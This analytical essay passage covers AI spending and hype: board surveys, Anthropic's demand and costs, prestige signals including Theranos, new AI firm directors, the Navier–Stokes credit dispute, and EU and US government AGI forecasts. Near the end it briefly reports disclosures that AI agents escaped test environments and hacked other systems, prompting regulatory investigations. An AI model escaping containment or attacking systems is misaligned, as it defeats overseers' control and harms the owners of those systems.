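Boards can also push for more AI than their chief executives want. Boston Consulting Group's *CEOs and Boards Are Aligned on AI in Theory* (2026) reports the firm's March 2026 survey of 351 chief executives and 274 directors. Their companies had annual revenue of at least $100 million, and 76% of the respondents came from private companies. Of the chief executives, 61% agreed that "My board is rushing AI transformation." More than half wanted their boards to better understand the gap between headlines and reality. One asked directors not to get "pressured into the perception that you're falling behind". Some directors, however, wanted their chief executive to be "more bullish" about AI.

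The survey covers companies that adopt AI, so it provides no direct evidence about the boards of frontier AI firms or the four big spenders. It also records what chief executives think of their boards, and a chief executive whose AI projects are behind schedule has a reason to call the board impatient. People tend to agree with survey statements, which may have raised the 61%. BCG, which sells advice on adopting AI, does not explain how it chose the respondents.

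BCG also suggests that directors who know less about AI are more afraid of missing out. It supports this with a chart in which 80% of directors who were "uncertain" of their own knowledge called their company's pace too slow or inconsistent. But only 2% of the directors chose "uncertain", so the 80% is about four people out of five. The idea is plausible, but the chart is almost no evidence for it.

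### How real the demand is

The best defence of this spending is that customers want the computing power and are paying for it. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, up 1,300% on a year earlier, and its revenue in the next three months was higher than that. About 80% of the first-half revenue came from businesses that pay by usage. OpenAI said in September that it had 1.2 billion weekly users.

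Anthropic's main problem in the third quarter was too little computing capacity. Demand exceeded what its long-term contracts covered, so it bought $5.0 billion of computing power at short notice, at a much higher price. It made an operating loss of $567 million, mainly because of these purchases and the charge for donations. Computing costs rose to 58% of revenue, from 48% in the second quarter. These results support the executives' argument, because Anthropic would have saved money by ordering more capacity earlier.

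In the first half of 2025 Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on computing, so it was reasonable to doubt that the business could cover its costs. By the first half of 2026 it was spending 55% of its revenue on computing, so sceptics who still say that nobody will pay for AI are overclaiming.

Rapid growth in 2026 doesn't guarantee that customers will still be spending enough in 2033, when Anthropic's minimum payments to Google end. Growth has already slowed a little. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose by $5.4 billion in the third quarter, compared with $6.8 billion in the second. Some customers may also be buying because their boards are in a hurry, before they know whether AI saves them money. These customers may spend less when they review their budgets.

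*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) reviewed the evidence up to May 2026 and concluded that AI was "a real technological revolution with localized bubble dynamics". Wang and Chen found that investment had grown faster than revenue in some parts of the industry, and considered highly valued private AI firms and speculative data-centre projects more fragile than the largest suppliers. The contracts help explain the difference. If demand fell, Google could use its spare data centres for other work or rent them to someone else, while Anthropic would still owe Google the minimum payment.

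## Prestige of directors, founders and discoveries

People who cannot judge a firm's technology or spending plans often judge the people associated with it instead. A famous director or admired founder can therefore raise expectations without anyone making a false statement.

### When a famous name is evidence

In economics, a "signal" is a visible fact that reveals something hidden. A signal is informative only if a bad firm would find it harder to obtain than a good one. Suppose a company sells a blood-testing machine. Support from a respected laboratory scientist who has tried the machine and would be embarrassed by its failure is a good signal, because the maker of a faulty machine would struggle to get it. A retired general's support reveals much less if the general cannot tell a faulty machine from a good one.

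To see how much this matters, suppose that half of all such machines work, and that experts who test the machines endorse 90% of those that work and 20% of those that don't.

| Who supports the machine | Chance that it works |
|---|---|
| Nobody yet | 50% |
| One expert who tested it | 82% |
| Three experts who tested it separately | 99% |
| One expert who tested it and two famous people who trust the expert | 82% |
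| Three famous people who trust one another | 50% |

Prestige misleads most when each supporter assumes that another has checked. The risk to their own reputations should give supporters a reason to check for themselves, but it may be a weak one. In the herding model described earlier, someone who makes the same mistake as respected colleagues loses little standing.

### Adding prestige before a listing

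In 2003, the management scholar Trevis Certo used signalling theory to argue that a company new to the stock market has no record with investors, so a prestigious board reassures them that it is legitimate. He did not test this argument against data. *Signaling Firm Value through Board Structure* (Certo, Daily and Dalton, 2001) had examined how boards relate to underpricing, which occurs when a company first sells its shares for less than they fetch once trading begins. It focused on new listings partly because earlier research had found no systematic link between boards and company performance. Such a test can show whether investors respond to a board, but not whether their response is justified.

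Companies seem to expect investors to respond to prestige. *Puttin' on the ritz* examined the prestigious people that 242 software companies recruited in the year before they went public. Much of the pattern was a "snowball", in which companies that already had prestige attracted more. But the study also found strong evidence of "dressing up", in which companies worked to improve their image before going public.

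However, the absence of famous directors is not a reliable warning. *Shoot for the stars?* followed 210 companies for five years after they listed between 2001 and 2004. It found that recruitment of prestigious directors also depended on whether chief executives and existing directors feared losing power or status to the newcomer.

### After a chief executive wins an award

Fame can also change how executives behave. In *Superstar CEOs*, Malmendier and Tate (2009) studied what happened after chief executives won awards from the business press. Their list had more than 250 winners from ten sources, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Superstar CEO Curse*.

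Chief executives who win awards tend to have just had an unusually good run, so their results would probably get worse even without the award. To allow for this, Malmendier and Tate estimated each chief executive's chance of winning from personal and company characteristics, then compared each winner with the non-winner whose chance was closest (*Superstar CEOs*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2009).

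The winners' companies later performed worse than the matched companies, while the winners' pay rose. The winners also spent more time on outside activities such as writing books and sitting on other boards. Their companies became more likely to practise earnings management, using accounting choices to make profits look better. Matching cannot remove every difference, since an executive who already planned to court publicity may be more likely to win, but it provides much stronger evidence than a list of celebrities who later failed.

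These effects were strongest at companies with weak governance, even though their chief executives were no more likely to win awards. This suggests a strong board can limit the damage. The study predates the frontier AI firms, but its results are most worrying for a company like SpaceX, whose board cannot dismiss its famous chief executive.

### Theranos

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos, a company that promised to run many blood tests on a few drops from a fingertip. In 2011 her scheduled ten-minute meeting with George Shultz, a former US secretary of state, lasted two and a half hours. Shultz joined the board that month, impressed by what he called her "purity of motivation". Fortune (2014) reported that nearly all the other outside directors had come to the company through him.

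The directors included Henry Kissinger, another former secretary of state, and William Perry, a former secretary of defence. Two former senators, a retired admiral, a retired general and two business leaders, from the bank Wells Fargo and the construction company Bechtel, also served. Directors & Boards' *Endnote* pointed out that only two of the 12 directors had medical backgrounds. They were a transplant surgeon and an epidemiologist, and neither was known for laboratory testing. The general, James Mattis, recalled asking Holmes why she wanted him, since he "was not a medical person". None of the directors had formal expertise in accounting, auditing or law.

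Fortune (2015) called the group impressive but not an appropriate board for a company valued at $9 billion. The group's prestige came largely from one man's trust in Holmes, so its famous names were not independent evidence.

In late 2015 journalists reported that Theranos's machines were inaccurate and that the company used standard equipment for most of its tests. One of the whistleblowers was Tyler Shultz, a former Theranos employee and George Shultz's grandson, according to LittleSis, a database of powerful people's connections. George Shultz and Admiral Gary Roughead later testified that they had not questioned Holmes about the public allegations. One of them said, "It didn't occur to me," according to California Healthline's *Former Theranos Directors Did Not Follow Up On Public Allegations*. A director needed no medical training to ask what share of patients' tests ran on the company's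 own machine.

That October Theranos cut its board to five people: Holmes, her chief operating officer Sunny Balwani, the company's outside lawyer David Boies, Mattis and Riley Bechtel. The new board said it stood "wholeheartedly" behind the company's management, Fortune (2015) reported. Theranos did not announce a board of qualified medical advisers until April 2016. It said they had been free to review its technology and its test data, including data for tests they chose. This kind of check could have made a famous name informative, but the announcement did not quote any of the advisers on what they saw, as Fortune (2016) noted.

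Juries convicted Holmes and Balwani of fraud in 2022. Mattis's career had hardly suffered by December 2016. According to Fortune (2016), he was still a Theranos director then, more than a year after the first reports, and was about to become US secretary of defence.

Unlike Theranos, frontier AI firms have main products that demonstrably work. A programmer can see whether Claude's code runs, but a patient could not easily tell whether a Theranos blood test was wrong. Businesses keep paying for these models after trying them, and rivals and academics test them too. Comparing these firms to Theranos is therefore an overstatement if it implies that the technology is fake. But customers cannot try an unreleased model, inspect most of the safety work behind it or verify a forecast about AGI, so a distinguished board may still win more trust for such claims than the evidence supports.

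### What the new directors and trustees could check

In July 2026 OpenAI appointed two bank chiefs, Robin Vince of BNY and David Vélez of Nubank, to the boards of both its non-profit foundation and its company. The same month Ben Bernanke, who ran the US Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis, joined the trust that elects most of Anthropic's directors. The table compares these three with three other people who joined these bodies in 2026. It draws on their published careers, so it may omit knowledge they gained elsewhere.

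| Appointee | Claims they are well placed to check | Claims they would need help to check |
|---|---|---|
| Robin Vince, OpenAI | Whether the firm can pay for the computing power it has ordered | Whether a new model is as capable as its developers believe |
| David Vélez, OpenAI | Forecasts of customer growth, especially abroad | Whether safety tests are adequate |
| Paul Christiano, OpenAI | How capable and how safe a model is | Whether sales forecasts are realistic |
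| Ben Bernanke, Anthropic | Predictions about jobs, growth and financial risk | How dangerous an unreleased model is |
| Christopher Stubbs, Anthropic | Whether a scientific result is sound and others can reproduce it | Whether the firm's spending is affordable |
| Vas Narasimhan, Anthropic | Whether a product goes through careful testing before release | What the test results reveal about a model |

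Robin Vince's appointment is a better signal about OpenAI's finances than about its technology. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he spent 26 years at the investment bank Goldman Sachs, including as chief risk officer and treasurer. That experience is useful on a board with hundreds of billions of dollars in commitments to question. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI adds Nubank CEO David Vélez and BNY Mellon CEO Robin Vince* (2026) reported that he would also join the audit committee, which would give him a direct role in checking the accounts, but OpenAI's announcement did not mention the committee role.

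Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, took the appointments as a sign that OpenAI was preparing for a listing, possibly in 2027. The appointments fit the "dressing up" pattern, but a company about to go public also needs directors who understand finance, so we can't determine the motive from the timing alone.

Bernanke can judge economic claims as well as almost anyone, and Anthropic says he will advise on its economic research. He has no financial reason to flatter the company, because trustees hold no shares in it and are paid only for their time and service. But his Nobel Prize in economics is no reason for investors to trust that Anthropic can control its models, and he doesn't claim expertise on that question.

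Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, joined the trust in October, days before Anthropic published its prospectus. According to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, he had written about keeping research reproducible when AI models give different answers to the same question, and he said he used AI tools every day. The other two trustees that month ran a global health charity and a national security think tank. Anthropic's prospectus describes the trust as "intended" to include expertise in AI safety, but none of the four was known mainly for work in that field. Mowshowitz concluded that the trust looked like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

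A trustee's independence can also be temporary. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge, left the trust in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, Kahn reports. Nothing suggests that he was lenient as a trustee, but trustees who hope for a job at the company would have reason not to offend it.

Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines, according to Anthropic. He should be able to recognise a weak testing process even when he cannot interpret the results himself.

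Christiano is the appointee best able to check technical claims. He founded a research group that works on aligning AI with human interests, and he has evaluated frontier models for the US government. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, so he knows the firm well but is less of an outsider than the two bankers. He votes on the foundation's board but is only an observer on the company's, according to the OpenAI Foundation.

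The announcements for Vince, Vélez, Bernanke and Christiano describe their distinguished careers but do not mention any model, accounts or test results that they examined before accepting. Their appointments were therefore weak evidence about the firms at first. They would become stronger evidence if the appointees later described what they had checked, especially if they had found something wrong.

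### Navier–Stokes and the race for credit

A discovery can bring a firm prestige too. Few investors can follow a proof about fluid flow, but many have heard of the $1 million prize for solving the Navier–Stokes problem. The problem is whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can, under the equations that describe it, reach infinite speed in a finite time. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

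Scientific American explained that the problem as officially written is solved, though many experts had pictured a solution without the outside force. The dispute is about credit. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, had been working together without their employers' involvement. By 15 August they had proved a similar result for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. They announced it about 12 hours before OpenAI's proof appeared, according to Quanta Magazine. Live Science reported Buckmaster's complaints, and OpenAI gave its version in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026).

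| Question | Buckmaster's account | OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|
| Why did OpenAI start? | It had heard about his and Alpöge's progress. | It heard a rumour on 1 September that two of the prize problems had been solved, and later realised that the rumour concerned the pair. |
| Why did it use an outside force? | Almost nobody else was taking that approach, so the choice was a "bright red flag". | It gave every version of the problem to different groups of AI agents, and this one succeeded. |
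| Did it use the pair's work? | He asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on his sessions with its coding tool, and did not get an answer. | Its researchers and agents saw none of the work before its release. |
| Did it try to deny Alpöge credit? | OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck wanted Alpöge's name left off a paper about the result. | OpenAI offered the pair a joint announcement that recognised their priority. |

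Bubeck denies trying to strip Alpöge of credit for his own work but has apologised for one remark, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*.

The similar approach is weaker evidence of copying than it first appears. OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet, so they may have found the published research by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa that Buckmaster and Alpöge were building on. The agents also solved the version of the Euler problem that has no outside force, which Buckmaster and Alpöge had not yet done. But OpenAI admits that a rumour prompted its effort. It also wrote that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, though it could not rule this out.

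Smithsonian Magazine quotes a firmer denial, that it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's prompts over the last two months to have influenced the system. Both statements can be true if any influence came from older data. The firmer one matters more because it covers the weeks around the pair's August breakthrough, but outsiders would need OpenAI's training records to confirm it.

The two sides also differ on how much the AI did alone, which affects how impressive the result is. Buckmaster says that OpenAI researchers first told him the model had received only the problem statement. OpenAI's published account describes more human help, with staff moving agents from other problems to this one, giving them the Euler solution and passing useful ideas between groups. The result was still a remarkable achievement for the model, but it would have been an overclaim to say that the AI solved the problem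 from the statement alone.

According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars" and said it would not claim the prize. It wanted to show the world how fast AI was progressing, and solving a famous problem does that better than solving an obscure one of equal difficulty. Whoever announces first also gets more of the attention. Buckmaster said he and Alpöge would have preferred to spend weeks making their AI-written proofs readable, and he apologised for releasing one write-up he called "AI slop".

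Because computers had checked the results, the rush raised little doubt about their correctness, but the checks could not settle who deserved credit. Buckmaster attributes much of his success to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, and thinks Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. The rumour that spread before the announcements had credited Anthropic.

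## How governments turn AGI forecasts into national missions

Officials are no better placed than most investors to test an unreleased AI model, so they too rely on well-known people in the industry. An executive's forecast can end up in a government speech, strategy or budget, and people who would discount it if it came from a company may trust it when it comes from a government. The forecast may also help justify a policy moonshot, a government programme built around one ambitious, publicly announced technological goal.

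### Von der Leyen's forecast

In February 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission (the EU's executive body), told a summit in Paris that "some expect" AI models to approach human reasoning within a year. She also announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI, of which companies and investors had pledged €150 billion (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*).

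By May, von der Leyen was attributing the forecast to "we" rather than "some". In her *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* (2025), she said that when the EU negotiated its current budget, it thought AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050. She then said, "Now we expect this to happen already next year." She gave no source for either date. She was arguing that the EU needed a more flexible budget, because it had allocated 90% of the current one in advance.

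The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, used a freedom of information request to find out where the forecast came from. Combs (2025) reports in *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence* that the Commission eventually cited statements by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Sam Altman of OpenAI. All three run companies that gain when governments expect AI to advance quickly. The Commission could have consulted its Scientific Advice Mechanism, which provides independent evidence and had already advised it on the use of AI in research, as ALLEA's *We Need a New European Institute for AI in Science* describes.

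On 10 November the council published an open letter from 73 scientists to von der Leyen, MLex reported in *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025). The scientists asked her to retract the forecast, check such marketing claims carefully and seek impartial scientific evidence. They wrote that the executives' claims came from ideology and the pursuit of profit, not from "empirical evidence and formal proof", as quoted in the Czech blog post *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025). A week later the letter had more than 200 signatures, according to *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* by Shrishak and Birhane (2025), who support the letter.

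RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment* reported a Commission spokesperson's reply that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI the next year, only saying that "progress is moving faster than older forecasts suggested". This is easier to defend than the speech, but it is a different claim because it drops the date. Some accounts of the dispute made the original claim stronger. MLex's summary has von der Leyen saying that AI would *reach* human-level reasoning, when she had said "approach".

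In May 2025 the evidence supported moving the forecast from 2050 to a much earlier date. Models were improving quickly, and a few experienced researchers, such as Shane Legg of DeepMind, had long expected AGI before 2030. But most of the AI researchers in the 2025 survey described earlier doubted that existing methods would produce it. It was therefore accurate to write "some expect", but "we expect" was an overclaim because it was based on three executives who were selling the technology.

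The forecast turned out quite well. In 2026 AI settled several of the hardest open problems in mathematics, which surely counts as approaching human reasoning in that field, although OpenAI's agents still failed many ordinary research tasks. The forecast's success does not justify its sourcing in hindsight, and the scientists were right about the sourcing. But they went too far in calling the forecast "inaccurate" before 2026 had begun. An executive's financial motive is a good reason to check a forecast, but it does not make the forecast false, and nobody can formally prove a prediction.

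The forecast mattered little to von der Leyen's argument about the budget. A flexible budget is useful whenever the future is uncertain, and she said in the same passage that nobody could know where innovation would lead. AGI forecasts could matter more in the Commission's AI Continent plan, which says the next generation of models should bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence". Shrishak and Birhane warn that such speculation costs taxpayers money, citing the Commission's generative AI project, at about €7 million over three years, and the EU's aim of tripling its data-centre capacity in five to seven years. The data centres are the better example because their owners need demand to keep growing for years, while the €7 million project is a poor one because it could be worth the money even if AGI never arrived.

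The Commission's choice of advisers is still in dispute. In June 2026, campaigners asked it to dismiss Jim Hagemann Snabe, its new envoy for industrial AI, over an alleged conflict of interest that "cannot be mitigated" (The Good Lobby, *Revoke the appointment of the AI Envoy*, 2026). US legislators also hear mostly from the industry, as Leach found in the Senate hearings on AI.

### A figure from a discredited study

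In September 2025 the EU's research commissioner, Ekaterina Zaharieva, said in a speech that AI "could drive patent filings up by almost 40%" in materials science. Her likely source was a paper by a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which reported a 39% increase, according to Science|Business. MIT had disowned the paper four months earlier, saying it had "no confidence" in the data's origin or validity.

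None of the materials scientists Science|Business contacted could name another source. A Commission spokesperson did not deny that the paper was the source, but pointed to "other studies", including an article in *Nature*. That article did not mention AI's effect on patents, and several scientists quoted in it were sceptical of technology firms' claims about new materials.

This mistake was much easier to avoid than von der Leyen's. Nobody could look up the state of AI in 2026, but an adviser who searched for the MIT paper would have found the university's statement. Although Zaharieva said "could" in her speech, listeners would still assume someone had measured the 40%. The Commission had set aside nearly €100 million for AI in science in 2026 and 2027, which gave it a reason to like the number.

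### The Genesis Mission

The largest US example is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025. Its goal is to make American research and engineering twice as productive, with twice the impact, within ten years. It relies on a forecast that AI will soon make scientists far more productive, which is similar to forecasts of AGI, though the mission does not promise AGI itself. The Department of Energy, which has 17 national laboratories and some of the world's fastest supercomputers, is building a shared platform of data, computers and AI models. It has also set researchers 26 challenges, ranging from fusion power to tracing smuggled nuclear material.

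The order gave the department 270 days, until August 2026, to show that a first version of the platform worked. It provided no new money, and the department was expected to redirect existing funds, according to *The Genesis Mission*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Funding has since come from several sources.

| Date | Amount | What it was for |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | $320 million | AI models and the platform, largely at national laboratories |
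| July 2026 | $293 million offered | Research on the challenges, with 278 projects selected |
| July 2026 | More than $5 billion | Commitments from more than 15 federal agencies |
| October 2026 | $159 million | 12 larger projects |

The December figure comes from *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025), and the $5 billion figure comes from the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). The amounts may overlap, so adding them could count some money twice. The administration also asked Congress for $1.2 billion for a new office of AI and quantum computing to support the mission, but a House subcommittee left the money out of its spending bill.

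Any money the department redirects to the mission has to come from other research. Darío Gil, the under secretary who runs the mission, has rejected reports that his office is diverting research funds to it (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). Critics find the mission's goals hard to reconcile with the administration's cuts to science agencies (Axios, 2026, *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push*).

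### What doubling would mean

Productivity would have to grow by 7.2% a year to double in ten years. CSIS notes that research spending and the number of researchers have been growing faster than their results, so the mission would also have to reverse a decline in productivity.

Officials also describe the goal in different ways. The White House has spoken of doubling America's research output, which the country could do by hiring twice as many scientists without making any of them more productive. Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026) quotes Gil on doubling the productivity and impact of a "trillion dollar-a-year R&D engine". That includes research by companies, which the Department of Energy does not control. Even $5 billion is only 0.5% of that annual spending, so most of the gain would have to come from researchers outside the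 mission who adopt its tools.

The best early data on how AI affects scientists come from outside the mission. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Google researchers, surveyed over 600 scientists, who reported that AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. If someone who works 40 hours can do the same work in 33, their productivity has risen by about 21%. This is a large gain for such a new technology, but the scientists estimated the time savings themselves, and Google sells AI. The scientists also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, which suggests that faster thinking helps less when experiments remain slow.

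Early in 2026 Gil told FedScoop, "We're going to show quite a lot of results this year." The Department of Energy's headline figures have mostly been counts of projects, partners and dollars, none of which measures productivity. In October the department announced an initiative in metascience, the study of how research works, to advance the doubling goal, according to its *The Energy Department is Ushering in a Golden Age of American Science* (2026). Without a starting figure and a method for measuring productivity, nobody will be able to say in 2035 whether the mission succeeded. The department could publish both within a year, even though that is too soon to expect a measurable change in national productivity.

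Some of Gil's other goals are much easier to check. He promised quantum computers that are not error-prone by 2028 and commercially viable fusion plants in the 2030s, according to Axios' *What's next for the Genesis Mission* (2026).

The mission's vocabulary has become more ambitious too. In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to say "superintelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. AI developers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. In July the Department of Energy had described its projects as "AI-enabled". Its October announcement, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026), promised discoveries with "Super Intelligence (SI)". One of the October projects has "AI Advantage"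 in its title, but the department says the project will produce data for training "SI models".

Trump called "super intelligence", the new term for AI, "much more accurate". Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* that some experts consider it more aspirational than accurate. They are right about most of the projects the term now covers, because renaming a model that predicts the shape of RNA does not make it superintelligent. The change also makes real progress harder to see, since an agency that already calls its software superintelligent has no separate term for software that actually is.

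### One goal or 26

The executive order presents the mission as comparable to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that supports the mission, objects that the Manhattan Project had one goal, while this mission has 26 challenges. In IFP's summary, only three challenges have a target expressed as a percentage or a multiple. One of these is to deliver nuclear reactors at least twice as fast and cut their operating costs by more than half. Others are described only as efforts to "accelerate" something.

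IFP also points out that the department has not decided whether the mission is mainly meant to solve the challenges or to build a platform for all scientists. The two aims need different staff, data and computers. IFP advises the department to pick a handful of goals, set numerical targets for them and report progress to Congress, which should then provide more money. It warns that a broad programme that fails to produce results would reduce long-term support for AI at the department.

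The government argues that shared tools can serve many goals at once. Federal agencies already hold enormous datasets, and the national laboratories have the computers to use them, but researchers in one agency often cannot access what another has. NASA alone plans to contribute more than 150 petabytes of observations. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, argued that America's greatest scientific achievements were "born of national mobilizations paired with the construction of new institutions". In July he announced 18 challenges that involve more agencies, including new challenges on childhood cancer and chronic disease.

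This is a good reason to build the platform, because it can be useful without serving a single goal. It is a weaker defence of the comparison with the Manhattan Project, whose leaders could test a bomb to see whether they had succeeded. Having more goals also doesn't seem to require making them vaguer. The department could keep all 26 and give each a numerical target and a deadline.

A long list has a political advantage. The July selection involved 342 institutions, including 142 universities and 157 companies, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). IFP expects members of Congress to object if a shorter list leaves out their state's laboratory. For the same reason, few of the people who know the programme best will want to call it a failure. At least 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic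 and Nvidia, have also signed agreements with the department, and they would lose prestige and access to federal data if the mission ended. The ten-year deadline is also politically useful, since most of the officials who set it will have left by then.

### Why large projects promise too much

Bent Flyvbjerg, an economic geographer who studies very large projects, has two explanations for why they so often disappoint. One is optimism. Planners focus on the details of their own project, picture it going well and forget how similar projects went. The other is strategic misrepresentation. Planners deliberately understate costs and overstate benefits because projects compete for money and the one that looks best on paper gets funded.

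In a 2002 study of 258 transport projects, Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl found that almost nine in ten cost more than planned, and that the average overrun across the whole sample was 28%. Honest mistakes should produce overestimates as well as underestimates, and planners should learn from them. But most of the errors were underestimates, and they had not shrunk in 70 years, so the three researchers concluded that lying was the best explanation.

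That conclusion is too strong, because selection can produce the same pattern without anyone lying. If ten teams make honest but imprecise estimates and a government funds the project that looks cheapest, it will tend to pick one whose team underestimated the cost. For the same reason, a government that funds the most exciting of ten AI proposals will tend to be disappointed. In research, unlike with railways, one great success can also make up for many failures.

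Optimism and deliberate exaggeration call for different remedies. An optimist needs better information, such as the results of earlier projects. Someone who exaggerates on purpose already has that information and will change only if exaggerating starts to hurt them. A mission can easily involve both, if an executive who believes the forecast briefs an official who exaggerates it to get a budget.

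### How to stop a reactor programme

Flyvbjerg recommends correcting for optimism with reference-class forecasting, which builds on work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. A planner starts with the distribution of results from similar past projects instead of the new project's plan, and adjusts the forecast only if there is good evidence that the new project is different.

The Genesis challenge on nuclear energy is a good candidate because it has numerical targets. It also has the largest of the July awards, $60 million over three years. In an invented example, the department finds 20 earlier programmes that promised to use new software to halve the time needed to deliver a complex plant.

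| Share of the promised time saved | Number of programmes |
|---|---|
| All of it | 2 |
| At least half, but not all | 4 |
| Some, but less than half | 8 |
| None | 6 |

The starting forecast would be a 10% chance of full success. The typical programme saved less than half of the time it promised to save, so a reactor that normally takes ten years and is promised in five would probably still take more than seven and a half.

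The department might reply that no earlier programme had AI as capable as the models of 2026. That AI may well speed up drafting safety documents or checking designs, but the new programme would face much the same delays as the old ones when pouring concrete or waiting for a large steel part. Staged funding lets the department find out how much the AI helps before it spends most of the money.

| Year | Budget | Condition for continuing |
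|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 million | Engineers with the AI tools redo part of an old licence application in half the usual time, and reviewers find no extra errors. |
| 2 | $20 million | Two real reactor projects finish their designs at least 30% sooner than similar projects without the tools. |
| 3 | $30 million | A working plant cuts its operating costs by at least 10%. Otherwise the department does not renew the award. |

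Suppose that 90% of programmes that would eventually succeed in full pass the first test, and 20% of the others do too. Passing would raise the chance of full success from 10% to 33%, and failing would lower it to about 1%. The programme would have a 27% chance of reaching the second year, so the department would spend an average of at most $23.5 million, instead of $60 million. In exchange, it would accept a 1% chance of cancelling a programme that would have succeeded.

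The stopping rule has to be public before the work begins, because a team that misses its target can nearly always find another measure that improved. The people who apply the rule should not work for the department or its partners. Officials could still ignore it, but only openly, which would make deliberate exaggeration a little riskier.

The mission already divides its awards into smaller first-phase and larger second-phase projects. IFP notes that the department can use flexible contracts that pay by milestone, and von der Leyen proposed in her 2025 speech that the EU release money only when projects meet agreed objectives. Strict stopping rules would suit basic physics less well, because nobody can schedule a discovery and teams might choose dull questions to be sure of passing. CSIS also worries that evaluation could stifle learning, and suggests that "the flexibility to fail well"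 may matter more than the initial design.

### Does talk of AGI distract regulators?

In 2023 Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Some critics think that such warnings help the firms. Cigarette companies used to cast doubt on evidence of present harm, but AI companies direct attention to possible future harm instead, argues Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*. The argument needs three premises:

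1. Warnings about AGI make officials pay more attention to future dangers.
2. Officials then do less about present harms, such as discrimination and deepfakes.
3. Rules on present harms would cost AI firms more than rules on future dangers.

There is good evidence that officials now pay more attention to future dangers. Kayser-Bril points out that societal collapse was not on the US government's 2016 list of AI risks or the Commission's 2021 list, whereas von der Leyen repeated the extinction warning in a speech in September 2023. The models had also improved a great deal by then, so the warnings may not fully explain the change.

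The evidence that present harms lost priority is weaker. Kayser-Bril says that von der Leyen pushed to water down much of the EU's AI Act a few months after that speech. But the Act, adopted in 2024, bans some present uses of AI and regulates others, such as hiring. Legislators also added duties for general-purpose models to the Commission's 2021 proposal, including safety tests for the most powerful models. So concern about powerful models led to additional binding rules for the leading firms. The critics' best evidence is that in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules on high-risk uses such as hiring, after the duties for general-purpose models had already begun to apply. But the reason it gave was that technical standards were not ready, not that AGI was more urgent.

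The online essay *AGI Hype* uses four scenarios to defend the claim about costs. If AGI arrives, the effect on the industry is unclear whichever policy governments choose. If it does not, rules for today's AI restrict the firms, while policies aimed at AGI leave them free to profit. Firms should therefore prefer policies aimed at AGI. This argument assumes that such policies put few limits on existing products, but recent laws do not fit that assumption well. A 2025 California law requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents, whether or not AGI arrives. In 2024 OpenAI opposed an earlier, stricter California bill on catastrophic harm, and it had little reason to do so if such rules put no burden on it.

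Regulators have also begun to act on dangers that once sounded remote. On 4 December 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The investigations respond to real incidents, not only to warnings about AGI. These incidents belong on both of the critics' lists, as a present harm and as a small example of the loss of control that the warnings describe. One commenter on *AGI Hype* similarly argued that policies designed for current harms may also help prevent worse ones.

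Firms' statements about regulation are poor evidence for either side. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. This is an odd request from people who want to avoid regulation, but it required nothing of them at the time. Kayser-Bril notes that Elon Musk and other executives called for a pause on new language models in 2023, and that none of them paused.

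The argument is more persuasive if firms benefit from national rivalry rather than from distraction. *AGI Hype* also argues that governments neglect safety when they see AGI as an asset in an arms race. A government that needs OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for a national mission has some reason to regulate both companies leniently. Nobody has shown that the Genesis agreements have had this effect, but an outsider could look for it by comparing how regulators treat the mission's partners with how they treat similar firms that did not sign.

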